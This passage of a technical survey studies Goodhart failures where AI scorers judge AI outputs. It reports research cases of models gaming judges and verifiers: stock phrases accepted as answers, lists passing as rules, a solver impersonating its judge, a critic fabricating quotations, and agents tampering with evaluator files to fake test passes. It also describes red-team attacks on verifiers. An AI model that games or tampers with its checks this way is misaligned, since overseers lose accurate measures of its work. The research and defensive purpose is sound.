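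Their solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose the judge gives 3 points for a closing check and 2 for a tidy layout, and the rewriting model tidies everything it rewrites. An untidy solution with no check scores 60. The rewrite with a check scores 65, so the check seems to be worth 5 points. The investigator then asks the model to remove the check, which gives a tidy solution that scores 62. Both rewrites are tidy, so the 3-point difference between them comes only from the check.

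If the original already has a check, a single rewrite instead underestimates the check's effect. The original scores 63, and a tidier rewrite without the check scores 62, so the check seems to be worth only 1 point. A second rewrite that puts the check back scores 65, so the two rewrites again differ by 3 points.

Reber and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. The first condition can fail because adding a check makes a solution longer and removing one makes it shorter. If the judge also rewards length, the double rewrite cannot separate the effect of the check from the effect of length.

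Side effects occur in practice. When Reber and colleagues rewrote chatbot responses to reverse their sentiment and then rewrote them again to restore it, the scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not return to their original distribution. They also point out that adding a feature to outputs that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from outputs that have it. The first effect is the relevant one for an interface where an optimizer may add the feature. RATE measures only the effect on U, but the auditor can grade the same pairs of rewrites to measure the effect on V.

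### What to edit at each kind of interface

The three causal graphs Manheim and Garrabrant draw require different edits. In the long-answer example, informativeness is a shared cause of V and U, and length lies on the path from informativeness to U. Adding information raises both V and U, while adding words without information raises only U. If the designers add information to every answer, the answers improve but length becomes less useful for choosing among them, as with the solutions that all spell out their steps.

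An intermediary is often a report. Suppose an orchestrator asks a sub-agent to repair a program and scores its completion report. A finished repair normally leads to a confident report, which leads to a high score. The investigator can write equally confident reports for unfinished repairs, without changing the programs, and see whether the orchestrator accepts the reports. If it does, a sub-agent can learn to get a high score by writing a confident report without finishing the repair. V may even fall, because later components will build on a repair that doesn't exist.

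Sampling does little to detect direct manipulation of the score, because ordinary outputs don't tamper with it. To check for manipulation, the investigator can rescore each output on a separate machine with a clean copy of the scorer and compare the result with the recorded score. If the two scores differ by more than the scorer's usual variation, something other than the output has affected the recorded score.

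### Near-empty answers that judges accept

The citation padding described earlier raised the score by adding irrelevant material to real explanations. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, discovered after a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The judge accepted them even though it had been given the reference answer.

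Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses, each either punctuation or an opening phrase, on five collections of reasoning questions. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection | Agreement with people |
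|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than the 7-billion-parameter model did, yet accepted five times as many empty answers. A team that chose between them by checking ordinary answers would have picked the worse judge. The usual remedy for noise, having the judges reason before answering and taking a majority of five verdicts, was also unreliable. It lowered the larger model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

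Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking and do not use Garrabrant's categories. Causal Goodhart seems the closest fit, because an opening phrase normally comes with a worked solution and the model learned to produce the phrase alone. But an answer that stops after its first few words is also far outside the ordinary range, which suggests extremal Goodhart. Adding the phrase to ordinary wrong answers could separate the two. If the judge then accepts more of them, the phrase itself raises the score. If not, the judge is failing on near-empty answers.

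A flaw like this matters in training only if the producer happens to write responses that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a flaw's exposure as the number of responses per training step that successfully exploit it. This is the total number of responses per step, multiplied by the rate at which the producer writes that kind of response and the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 0.5% of responses and works 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. One that appears in 2% and works 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, so the producer should find it first.

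Lyu and colleagues trained a small model in 36 main runs against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of these runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. However, they had to plant the tricks in the model's preliminary training, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. Without planting, the model exploited no flaws within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a response with a successful trick is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

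Their results also confirm that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a misleading guide to how well it resists exploitation. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but models trained on hard problems learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning could lead models to exploit verifiers fine-tuned for mathematics. Newer judges may be harder to exploit, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds of trick that Lyu and colleagues tried.

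### Lists where the task asked for a rule

An investigator can also edit the task and leave the output alone. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the output gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so an output that just lists the eastbound trains also passes.

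Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and ran the same output on the renamed puzzle. A genuine rule still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer refer to anything. The check also catches lists written in the form of a rule, which a person skimming the outputs might miss.

GPT-5-nano produced 368 lists or disguised lists that passed the original verifier, while GPT-5 produced 4 and GPT-4o none. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Most came from the harder puzzles.

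Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The comparison between models is only moderate evidence for this, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models that certainly had such training produced no lists. Olmo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. When the original verifier supplied the reward, its scores began to exceed the renaming check's at about step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the renaming check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This was one comparison on one kind of puzzle, but few studies isolate the scorer's effect so cleanly.

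The researchers call these outputs reward shortcuts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the correct directions are an intermediary, because finding the rule leads to them and they lead to acceptance. A model that writes the directions straight from the puzzle is accepted without finding the rule.

### How a scorer learns to reward the wrong feature

A scorer can learn to reward a useless feature that never influenced people's preferences. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show this for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, using a simple model that gives each feature of an answer a weight. In this model, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, so the same reasoning applies to a simple reward model.

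Take one useful feature, informativeness, and one useless feature, length. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's value. Let μᵢ and μₗ be the average differences in informativeness and length, let Σᵢᵢ be the average squared difference in informativeness, and let Σᵢₗ be the average product of the two differences. If the scorer's preferences are still weak, the weight it learns for length is proportional to

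Σᵢᵢμₗ − Σᵢₗμᵢ.

The first term is the mean bias, which arises when preferred answers are longer on average. The second is leakage, which arises when differences in length are correlated with differences in informativeness. Suppose Σᵢᵢ = 1, μᵢ = 0.5 and Σᵢₗ = 0.4. The weight on length is zero only if μₗ = 0.2. The scorer rewards length if μₗ is higher and penalizes it if μₗ is lower, even though people are indifferent to length.

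More data from the same source does not help, because it gives better estimates of these averages without changing them. Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the useless feature. A coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as preferred. Length predicts nothing in these pairs, so training reduces its weight. In a simple case, the weight falls to at most

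αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² are the average squared differences in the useless feature in ordinary pairs and ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the limit is 37.5%.

They tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. A hotel's quality depended on features such as price and distance, but in the training data, irrelevant features such as lobby size correlated with quality. On similar data, the model chose correctly 92.3% of the time with ordinary DPO and 92.4% with ties, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished the two versions. When the correlation was reversed, the model chose correctly 64.2% of the time with ordinary DPO and 86.7% with ties.

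### Training on edited pairs

The editing test produces the pairs needed for this remedy. A pair in which the edit changed U and left V alone is a tie that the scorer currently gets wrong. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that such ties are the most useful. The scorer learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally, so their simplest method picks the ties with the largest difference in score. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. When the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in a response, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

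If an edit destroys an output's value, the edited version should count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them all. The new judge accepted 0.1% of near-empty answers on average, and its agreement with people was 0.90. The edited examples account for only part of that low acceptance rate, because a judge trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1%. Adding the edited examples lowered the worst-case rate by more, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

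Both methods depend on someone being able to tell whether an edit changed V. In a discussion of the forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader supposes that people cannot know the true quality of an answer and have only a quick judgement and a careful one. The reply concedes that ties can only reduce the scorer's reliance on the quick judgement, and cannot make the scorer better than the careful one. At the mathematics interface, if the teacher also overrates neat layouts, the judge will learn to do the same from the ties.

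### Correcting the score or scoring the cause

Retraining is not always possible, particularly when the judge is a commercial model. A team can then control for the feature, for example by comparing only answers of similar length or by subtracting the effect that the editing test found. In the invented example, subtracting the effect means taking 0.5 off the score of every long answer.

That correction stops padding from raising the score, but it also removes the scoring advantage of naturally long answers, which were better by 0.4. If the system only selects answers and nothing is lengthening them, the correction makes its choices worse. The correction is worth making when the producer trains on the score, or when someone rewrites prompts to raise it.

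Scoring the cause avoids this trade-off. The scorer of long answers could count the relevant facts in each answer, and the orchestrator could run the repaired program without reading the report. Helff and colleagues' renaming check does the same for logic puzzles by testing whether the output works as a rule. Hiding information from the scorer is sometimes enough. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt but kept the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics. On general reasoning, where answers are harder to judge without the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

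Causal reward modelling tries to make the scorer respond only to features that make an output better. Moya, Matlia and colleagues mention reward models that separate length from quality, and methods that train on pairs edited to differ in length. These methods mostly need someone to name the useless feature first. For cases where nobody can, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues suggest trying a list of plausible candidates, such as length, style and formatting, or building tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts. Such pairs differ in many features at once. They have not shown how to construct good ties automatically for ordinary preference data.

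A team can list candidates by looking for features that have become more common in high-scoring outputs or over the course of training. It can then test them in order of exposure, as Lyu and colleagues' results suggest. The list will omit any feature nobody thought to count, so fixing one flaw can expose another. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the tricks, and each time training produced a different trick.

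## Testing for a producer that works against the scorer

An editing test can show that a particular feature fools the current scorer. The producer may find a new one after the scorer is repaired, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' runs, depending on what it is optimizing and what it can learn about the scorer.

### Two models of an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant name one of their models after Campbell's law, psychologist Donald Campbell's observation that the more institutions rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The score is U = V + X, where X is the scorer's error. An agent with its own goal W knows this and favours outputs for which W × X is high. If X averages zero and is independent of W, then W × X is uncorrelated with W across all outputs. But the system then selects for high U, which removes most of the outputs with a negative X, and among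 those that remain, W × X and W are positively correlated.

Suppose an outside supplier's solutions have an average V of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's error on each is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. Half the solutions are cheap to produce and half are expensive. The system accepts any solution that scores above 80. If the supplier sends everything, the accepted solutions have an average V of 76.4, and half of them are cheap.

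Now the supplier sends only the cheap solutions that the judge overrates and the expensive ones that it underrates. Half of what it sends is still cheap, so checking the supply would reveal nothing odd. But about 99% of the accepted solutions are now cheap. Their average V falls only to 75.4, because the example assumes that cheap solutions are as good as expensive ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's 2017 post introducing the four variants, points out that V and W usually compete for the same resources. If cheap solutions are also worse, the loss is larger.

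The other model is the cobra effect, in which the scorer's reward changes the agent's goal:

new W = old W + U.

Suppose the supplier's contract now pays by score. Correcting a wrong middle step raises the score by 5 points but costs the supplier the equivalent of 6. Adding a confident closing line raises the score by 4 and costs 1. The supplier would lose 1 by correcting the step and gain 3 by adding the line, so it adds the line, and V does not change. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes a similar condition for agents that tamper with their own reports, which is that deceiving the person in charge has to be easier than achieving the goal.

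Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect if the agent causes causal Goodhart by changing some cause of the score that was constant or unobserved when the designers checked the score. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects hard for U, which worsens the noise or pushes outputs beyond the scorer's range.

In the Campbell's law model, the producer must be able to predict the scorer's errors before any scoring happens, whereas in the cobra effect model it can start without this knowledge and learn from the rewards it receives.

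### Whether a trained producer is an adversary

A generator trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen judge, one that stays the same throughout training, counts as an adversary in some senses that researchers give the word "adversarial", but not in others.

For adversarial Goodhart, *Goodhart Taxonomy* requires an agent with a different goal, W, that knows the system is optimizing the proxy U. One of its examples is the treacherous turn, in which an AI does what people want until it has the power to pursue its own goal instead. By this standard, a trained generator is an adversary only if it has a goal W that persists when the score is not at stake.

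Gao and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model in training actively manipulates the proxy. They do not mention a separate goal. Manheim likewise defines multi-agent failures by the harm that one agent's actions do to another's optimization, whether or not anyone is malicious. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title as a broader term that does not depend on the agent's goals. It covers any behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying another student's homework.

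The cobra model lies between these positions. If training adds U to the generator's goal, even a generator that started with no goal ends up with one that differs from V. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward, so a network with no goal in any interesting sense could produce the same outputs.

If the definition of an adversary requires a separate goal W, the investigator has to test for that goal. One way is to change the scorer and see which effects persist. A producer whose goal is to save computation should save it under every scorer, though by different means. The investigator can also audit outputs that the producer has been led to treat as unscored. A producer that took care only in order to pass would stop taking care on those outputs.

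If search directed at the scorer's errors is enough, the investigator can ignore W and test a specific producer, with a given amount of training and information, against a specific scorer. The result holds only for that combination. This approach seems better for most interfaces because the investigator doesn't have to establish what goal a neural network has. The test will also catch a producer with a separate goal if it acts on that goal during the test. It will miss a producer that behaves well until the test is over, so a clean result is weak evidence against a treacherous turn.

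### A solver that impersonated its judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a capable producer against a weaker scorer and measured what happened to both. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's verdicts supply the reward. The producer, called the solver, was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It worked on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The scorer, called the judge, was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training.

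For each solution, the judge read the question and the visible working and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the fraction of votes in favour. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

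They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict matches the truth and about 0 when verdicts and truth are unrelated:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of every 100 solutions are correct throughout training. At first the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.72 and an MCC of 0.61. Later it accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.96 and the MCC has fallen to 0.20, although the solver is no better at mathematics.

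The real experiment followed this pattern. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver began to insert commentary in which it impersonated the judge or a critic that was not taking part. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

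This is adversarial Goodhart by Gao and colleagues' definition, since the solver was manipulating the judge. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the solver had a separate goal. Its prompt told it to convince a judge who might be less capable, so persuasion was part of the task.

A further test suggests that the reward mattered more than any goal in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong final answers. These solvers started with much lower accuracy, but training overrode the instruction, and their peak accuracy was similar to that of ordinary solvers. They also took longer to begin exploiting a weakened judge, perhaps because they first had to learn to ignore the prompt. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. A goal learned in earlier training might be harder to remove.

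The exploits also carried over easily to new problems. When the solver trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on held-out ones. When the judge scored it instead, the gap was much smaller, and it stayed fairly small even when Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, the solver could learn a trick that works on every problem from a few on which the judge is easily fooled, and a held-out set offers no protection unless somebody audits the answers.

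### Adding a critic

The experiment was meant mainly to test debate, in which a second player, the critic, argues against the solver before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues used the same model for both players, with different prompts. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing errors that the judge would have missed.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
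|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More usefully, accuracy held up after its peak when there was a critic, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. A team without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so it needs a method that keeps accuracy from falling if training runs too long.

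The evidence is good but not conclusive. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The estimate rests on three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic, so some of their stability could come from slower training. However, both players seem to have more or less stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

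A critic is also a producer whose output the judge scores, so it can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance, but they also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error fully. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved the solver's accuracy while the critic increasingly deceived the judge.

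Even with limits, the critic did not review solutions honestly. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, and it sometimes objected to ambiguous wording in a problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the ordinary judge.

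Some plausible alternatives did worse than the judge alone. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, on the theory that a wrong solution would be easier to spot beside a correct one. The solver exploited this judge faster because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness, though this result comes from a preliminary run without held-out problems. Requiring numbered steps of limited length should have made checking easier, but it lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

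### Signs that a producer is working against the scorer

One sign is that the producer's errors are concentrated where the scorer is weak. The errors the scorer accepts always follow this pattern, even if the producer hasn't adapted to it. Suppose half of a generator's errors are in the last line and half in the middle steps, and the judge misses 10% of last-line errors and 50% of middle-step errors. About 83% of the errors it accepts will then be in the middle steps. The investigator therefore has to look at all the errors, including those in rejected solutions, and compare them with errors from a version of the generator never influenced by the judge's scores. If middle-step errors make up 50% of all errors in that version and 85% in the current one, the generator has adapted to the judge.

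A producer can also steer towards types of output that the scorer measures badly. Manheim models an opponent that can see how noisy the victim's metric is in each case and select cases accordingly. In the earlier example, the judge's errors were larger on algebraic solutions than on arithmetic ones, so a high score was weaker evidence of quality in algebra. A producer that moved its weaker solutions into algebra would get more of them accepted without hiding any particular mistake.

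Outputs are easier to spot when they contain text aimed at the scorer, such as a predicted verdict, an imitation of the judge's format or a claim that a check has already succeeded. This text does nothing for the student, so the investigator can delete it and score the solution again. A large drop in the score shows that the text was influencing the judge. Finding no such text is only weak evidence that the producer isn't exploiting the judge, because it can do so without mentioning the judge. For example, some judges accept near-empty answers. In the debate runs, the solver did not impersonate the judge late in training but still took shortcuts.

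The failure may also depend on what the producer can learn about the scorer. To test this, the investigator runs the same producer with no description of the scorer, with a general description, and with the scorer's full instructions. Even an honest producer may score higher with the full instructions, since they explain what the task requires. The investigator therefore compares rates of accepted errors rather than scores. The rate should stay level or fall if the producer uses the information only to do better work.

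*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that keeping a proxy secret may help against adversaries of limited intelligence. Secrecy gives less protection during training, because every reward carries some information about the scorer. Secrecy also makes the scorer harder for outsiders to check.

The remaining sign is that a new exploit appears after a repair, which takes a longer test to establish.

### Patching the scorer and testing again

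In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for exploits and their repair. Their tasks required agents to work in a computer terminal or speed up programs, and other programs checked the results. The procedure below adapts theirs to the mathematics interface and adds further tests of the generator.

1. Audit a sample of solutions and record each kind of accepted error. Save the current generator and judge.
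2. Separate the judge from the generator. The judge should receive only the finished solution and run where the generator cannot change anything.
3. Instruct a model to get wrong solutions accepted, and let it read the judge's instructions. Have the teacher confirm that each accepted solution really is wrong.
4. Patch the judge against the confirmed exploits. A reviewer who did not write the patch checks that it has not changed what counts as a good solution.
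5. Give the patched judge solutions that the teacher has already approved, then new ones from a solver that knows nothing about the patch. Reject the patch if correct solutions fail.
6. Rescore the old exploits, then test the generator itself: first the saved version unchanged, then the saved version with a description of the patch, and finally a version with further training against the patched judge. Audit new solutions from each.
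7. Attack the patched judge again, and repeat until the attacks fail within a fixed budget. Finish with a stronger attacker that took no part in the earlier rounds.

The results of step 6 help to separate the explanations.

| What happens after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accepted errors fall and stay low through further training | The patch fixed an isolated flaw, at least at this level of pressure |
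| Accepted errors fall, then return in a new form after further training | Training is searching for the scorer's errors |
| A new exploit appears once the generator reads about the patch, without training | The generator is using its knowledge of the scorer, so a separate goal is worth investigating |
| Other accepted errors continue at their old rate | These flaws existed before the patch and are not a response to it |

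Recognising the last row requires the sample from step 1. Without that sample, a trick that had been in 2% of solutions all along could look like a reaction to the repair.

### How well repeated repairs worked

Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks before repairing anything. They instructed three leading models to pass the tasks without doing the work and gave them no access to the checking programs. The models found exploits in 409 tasks. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so blocking one left others open.

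In the main experiment on Terminal Bench, a collection of such tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna played both the attacker and the repairer for up to fifteen rounds. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with three stronger models. The table gives the success rate of one of these, Claude Opus 5, on 102 tasks.

| State of the verifier | Honest solutions | Attacks without information | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
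|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated from the agent | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation blocked most published exploits but hardly affected an attacker who could read the code. The repeated repairs, made by a weaker model, helped against both, but the attacker who could read the code still succeeded in most attempts.

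The contrast was sharper on KernelBench, whose tasks involve speeding up GPU programs. After the repairs, Opus 5 never succeeded at cheating without access to the verifier's code, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it. A team that had tested only with uninformed attackers would have declared that verifier sound. These rates measure how often a model succeeds when told to cheat, and don't show how often it would cheat during ordinary work.

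Repairing once was less effective than repairing repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues collected up to fifteen successful attacks on the separated verifiers and had the model repair the verifiers against all of them at once. Informed attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time when the repair had to pass the usual validation. Without validation they succeeded 72.5% of the time, but the pass rate for honest solutions fell to 83.0%.

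One software task shows why the rounds mattered. The repairer added trustworthy tests, but the attacker tampered with a component they relied on. When the repairer replaced that component, the attacker tampered with the replacement. Later attacks fabricated answers to known test cases or ended the tests early. After the last repair, Opus 5 failed in all three informed attempts. It succeeded in all three against the verifier that had been repaired only once, because that verifier still relied on a component Opus 5 could alter.

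What the attacker knew during the repairs also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the verifier's code from the weaker attacker, Opus 5's informed attacks later succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% when the weaker attacker had the code. An attacker used for testing should therefore know more than the producer probably will.

Validation also helped keep patches from rejecting honest solutions. Without any of the checks on patches, the success rate of informed attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but the pass rate of honest solutions fell to 71.2%, so much of the apparent security came from rejecting good work. Testing patches only against old solutions was not enough to catch this. One patch accepted all eleven saved solutions to a task but blocked a file that a new, legitimate solution needed, and the problem was found only by having a fresh solver attempt the task.

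Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model against their repaired verifiers, so their results do not show whether the repairs survive reinforcement learning. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports one repair that apparently did survive it. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution, and a language-model judge compares free text such as messages.

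When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. The agent filled the message with increasingly complex, code-like text that contained no useful answer but overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it. The researchers then added a style check on the message for every task and saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

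The style check probably worked because it excluded a whole class of outputs, whereas a rule against one string would have left many variants available. Froger and colleagues give no rates and do not say how long the later training lasted, so it is hard to know how much pressure the repair withstood. Lyu and colleagues had much worse results with single rules.

Froger and colleagues tested their verifier by altering reference solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and it responded correctly. They point out that this catches only behaviour somebody anticipated, so they also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 real runs. It agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language-model judge working alone. Those runs came from agents attempting the benchmark in the usual way. An agent trained against the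 verifier produces different outputs, so the runs the verifier accepts from it need a separate audit for errors.

### An expectation from 2022

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but that later systems might become capable of them, possibly with an abrupt change in behaviour. They warned that their formulas for the rise and fall of V might then no longer hold.

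By their own definition, this has now happened. By late in training, Kenton and colleagues' solver was manipulating its judge in nearly every solution, without any instruction to cheat. Froger and colleagues' agent overwhelmed a judge in a way the developers had not foreseen. Zeng and colleagues show that current models can defeat many verifiers when asked to, including some that another model has repeatedly repaired. The question is still open under the stricter definition in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, because none of these experiments found a goal that persisted apart from the reward or the instructions.

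It is also unclear whether the formulas still hold. Accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' baseline rose and then fell, much as V did in 2022, but they plotted it against training steps rather than KL distance. So nobody can tell from those curves whether a turning point estimated early in training, before the solver began to impersonate its judge, would have been accurate.

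## Which failure dominates at which kind of interface

Few teams have the resources to run every test at every interface. Five features of an interface suggest which failure to expect, and a team can usually identify most of them from the system's design.

### Features that predict the failure

The dominant failure depends mostly on whether the system uses scores to select among outputs or to train the producer. Selection can only pick something the producer would have written without it, so it mostly leads to regressional failures and, when there are many outputs to choose from, extremal ones. Training can make a rare feature appear in every output, which makes causal failures much more likely.

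The damage from selection can be mild. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used best-of-n to choose a robot's actions with a deliberately imperfect verifier. Across 60 cases, raising n from 1 to 75 increased safe completion of the task from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The verifier's errors removed almost half of the possible gain but did not reverse it. In one group of tasks, which the researchers chose because it showed the problem, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

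The second feature is the amount of optimization pressure. More pressure exposes rarer errors. Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw affecting only the top fraction δ of the score ranking can change the average of V under best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of V. For a flaw in the top thousandth, that limit is 1.6% of the range at n = 16. But a training run with 256 responses per step would produce about 77 responses in the top thousandth over 300 steps, even if training did not make them more common. Very high scores are not always a bad sign, though. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate among the highest ones.

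Which failure dominates also depends on whether the producer can change anything the scorer reads besides the output. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks, using an evaluator that loaded files the model had supplied. Earlier training documents had told the models how such files can make failing tests look like passes. All four models came to pass this evaluator more often than a strict one that ran the solution separately, and tampering explained most of the difference. In another set of runs, where the prompt described the tricks and prohibited them, tampering still appeared, but later and less often.

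Feedback from the scorer makes a producer more likely to find a trick. Hu and colleagues showed other models examples of the tampering code. GPT-5.5 copied the trick in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. When a first attempt failed and it could revise using the evaluator's error messages, it tampered in about 15% of cases after seeing three examples and 25% after seeing ten. The cases that reached revision were the harder ones, so feedback may not account for the whole increase.

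The last feature is how capable the producer is relative to the scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of medical and scientific criteria, with either a weak or a strong verifier checking each criterion. The weak verifier agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong verifier 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

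### What to expect at five interfaces

The table applies these features to five common interfaces. The last column shows which expectations are based on experiments and which are inferred only from how the interface works.

| Interface | Expected dominant failure | Sign that would confirm it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sampler with a reranker | Regressional, with extremal failures at large n | Audited value rises with n, but by less than the score; a later fall points to extremal failure | Experiment |
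| A generator trained against a frozen judge | Causal at first, then a continuing search for the judge's errors | The judge accepts more outputs while audited correctness stalls or falls | Experiment |
| A sub-agent that reports its own completion to an orchestrator | Causal, through the report | Rewriting the report changes the verdict although the work is the same | Mostly inference, with related experiments on code review |
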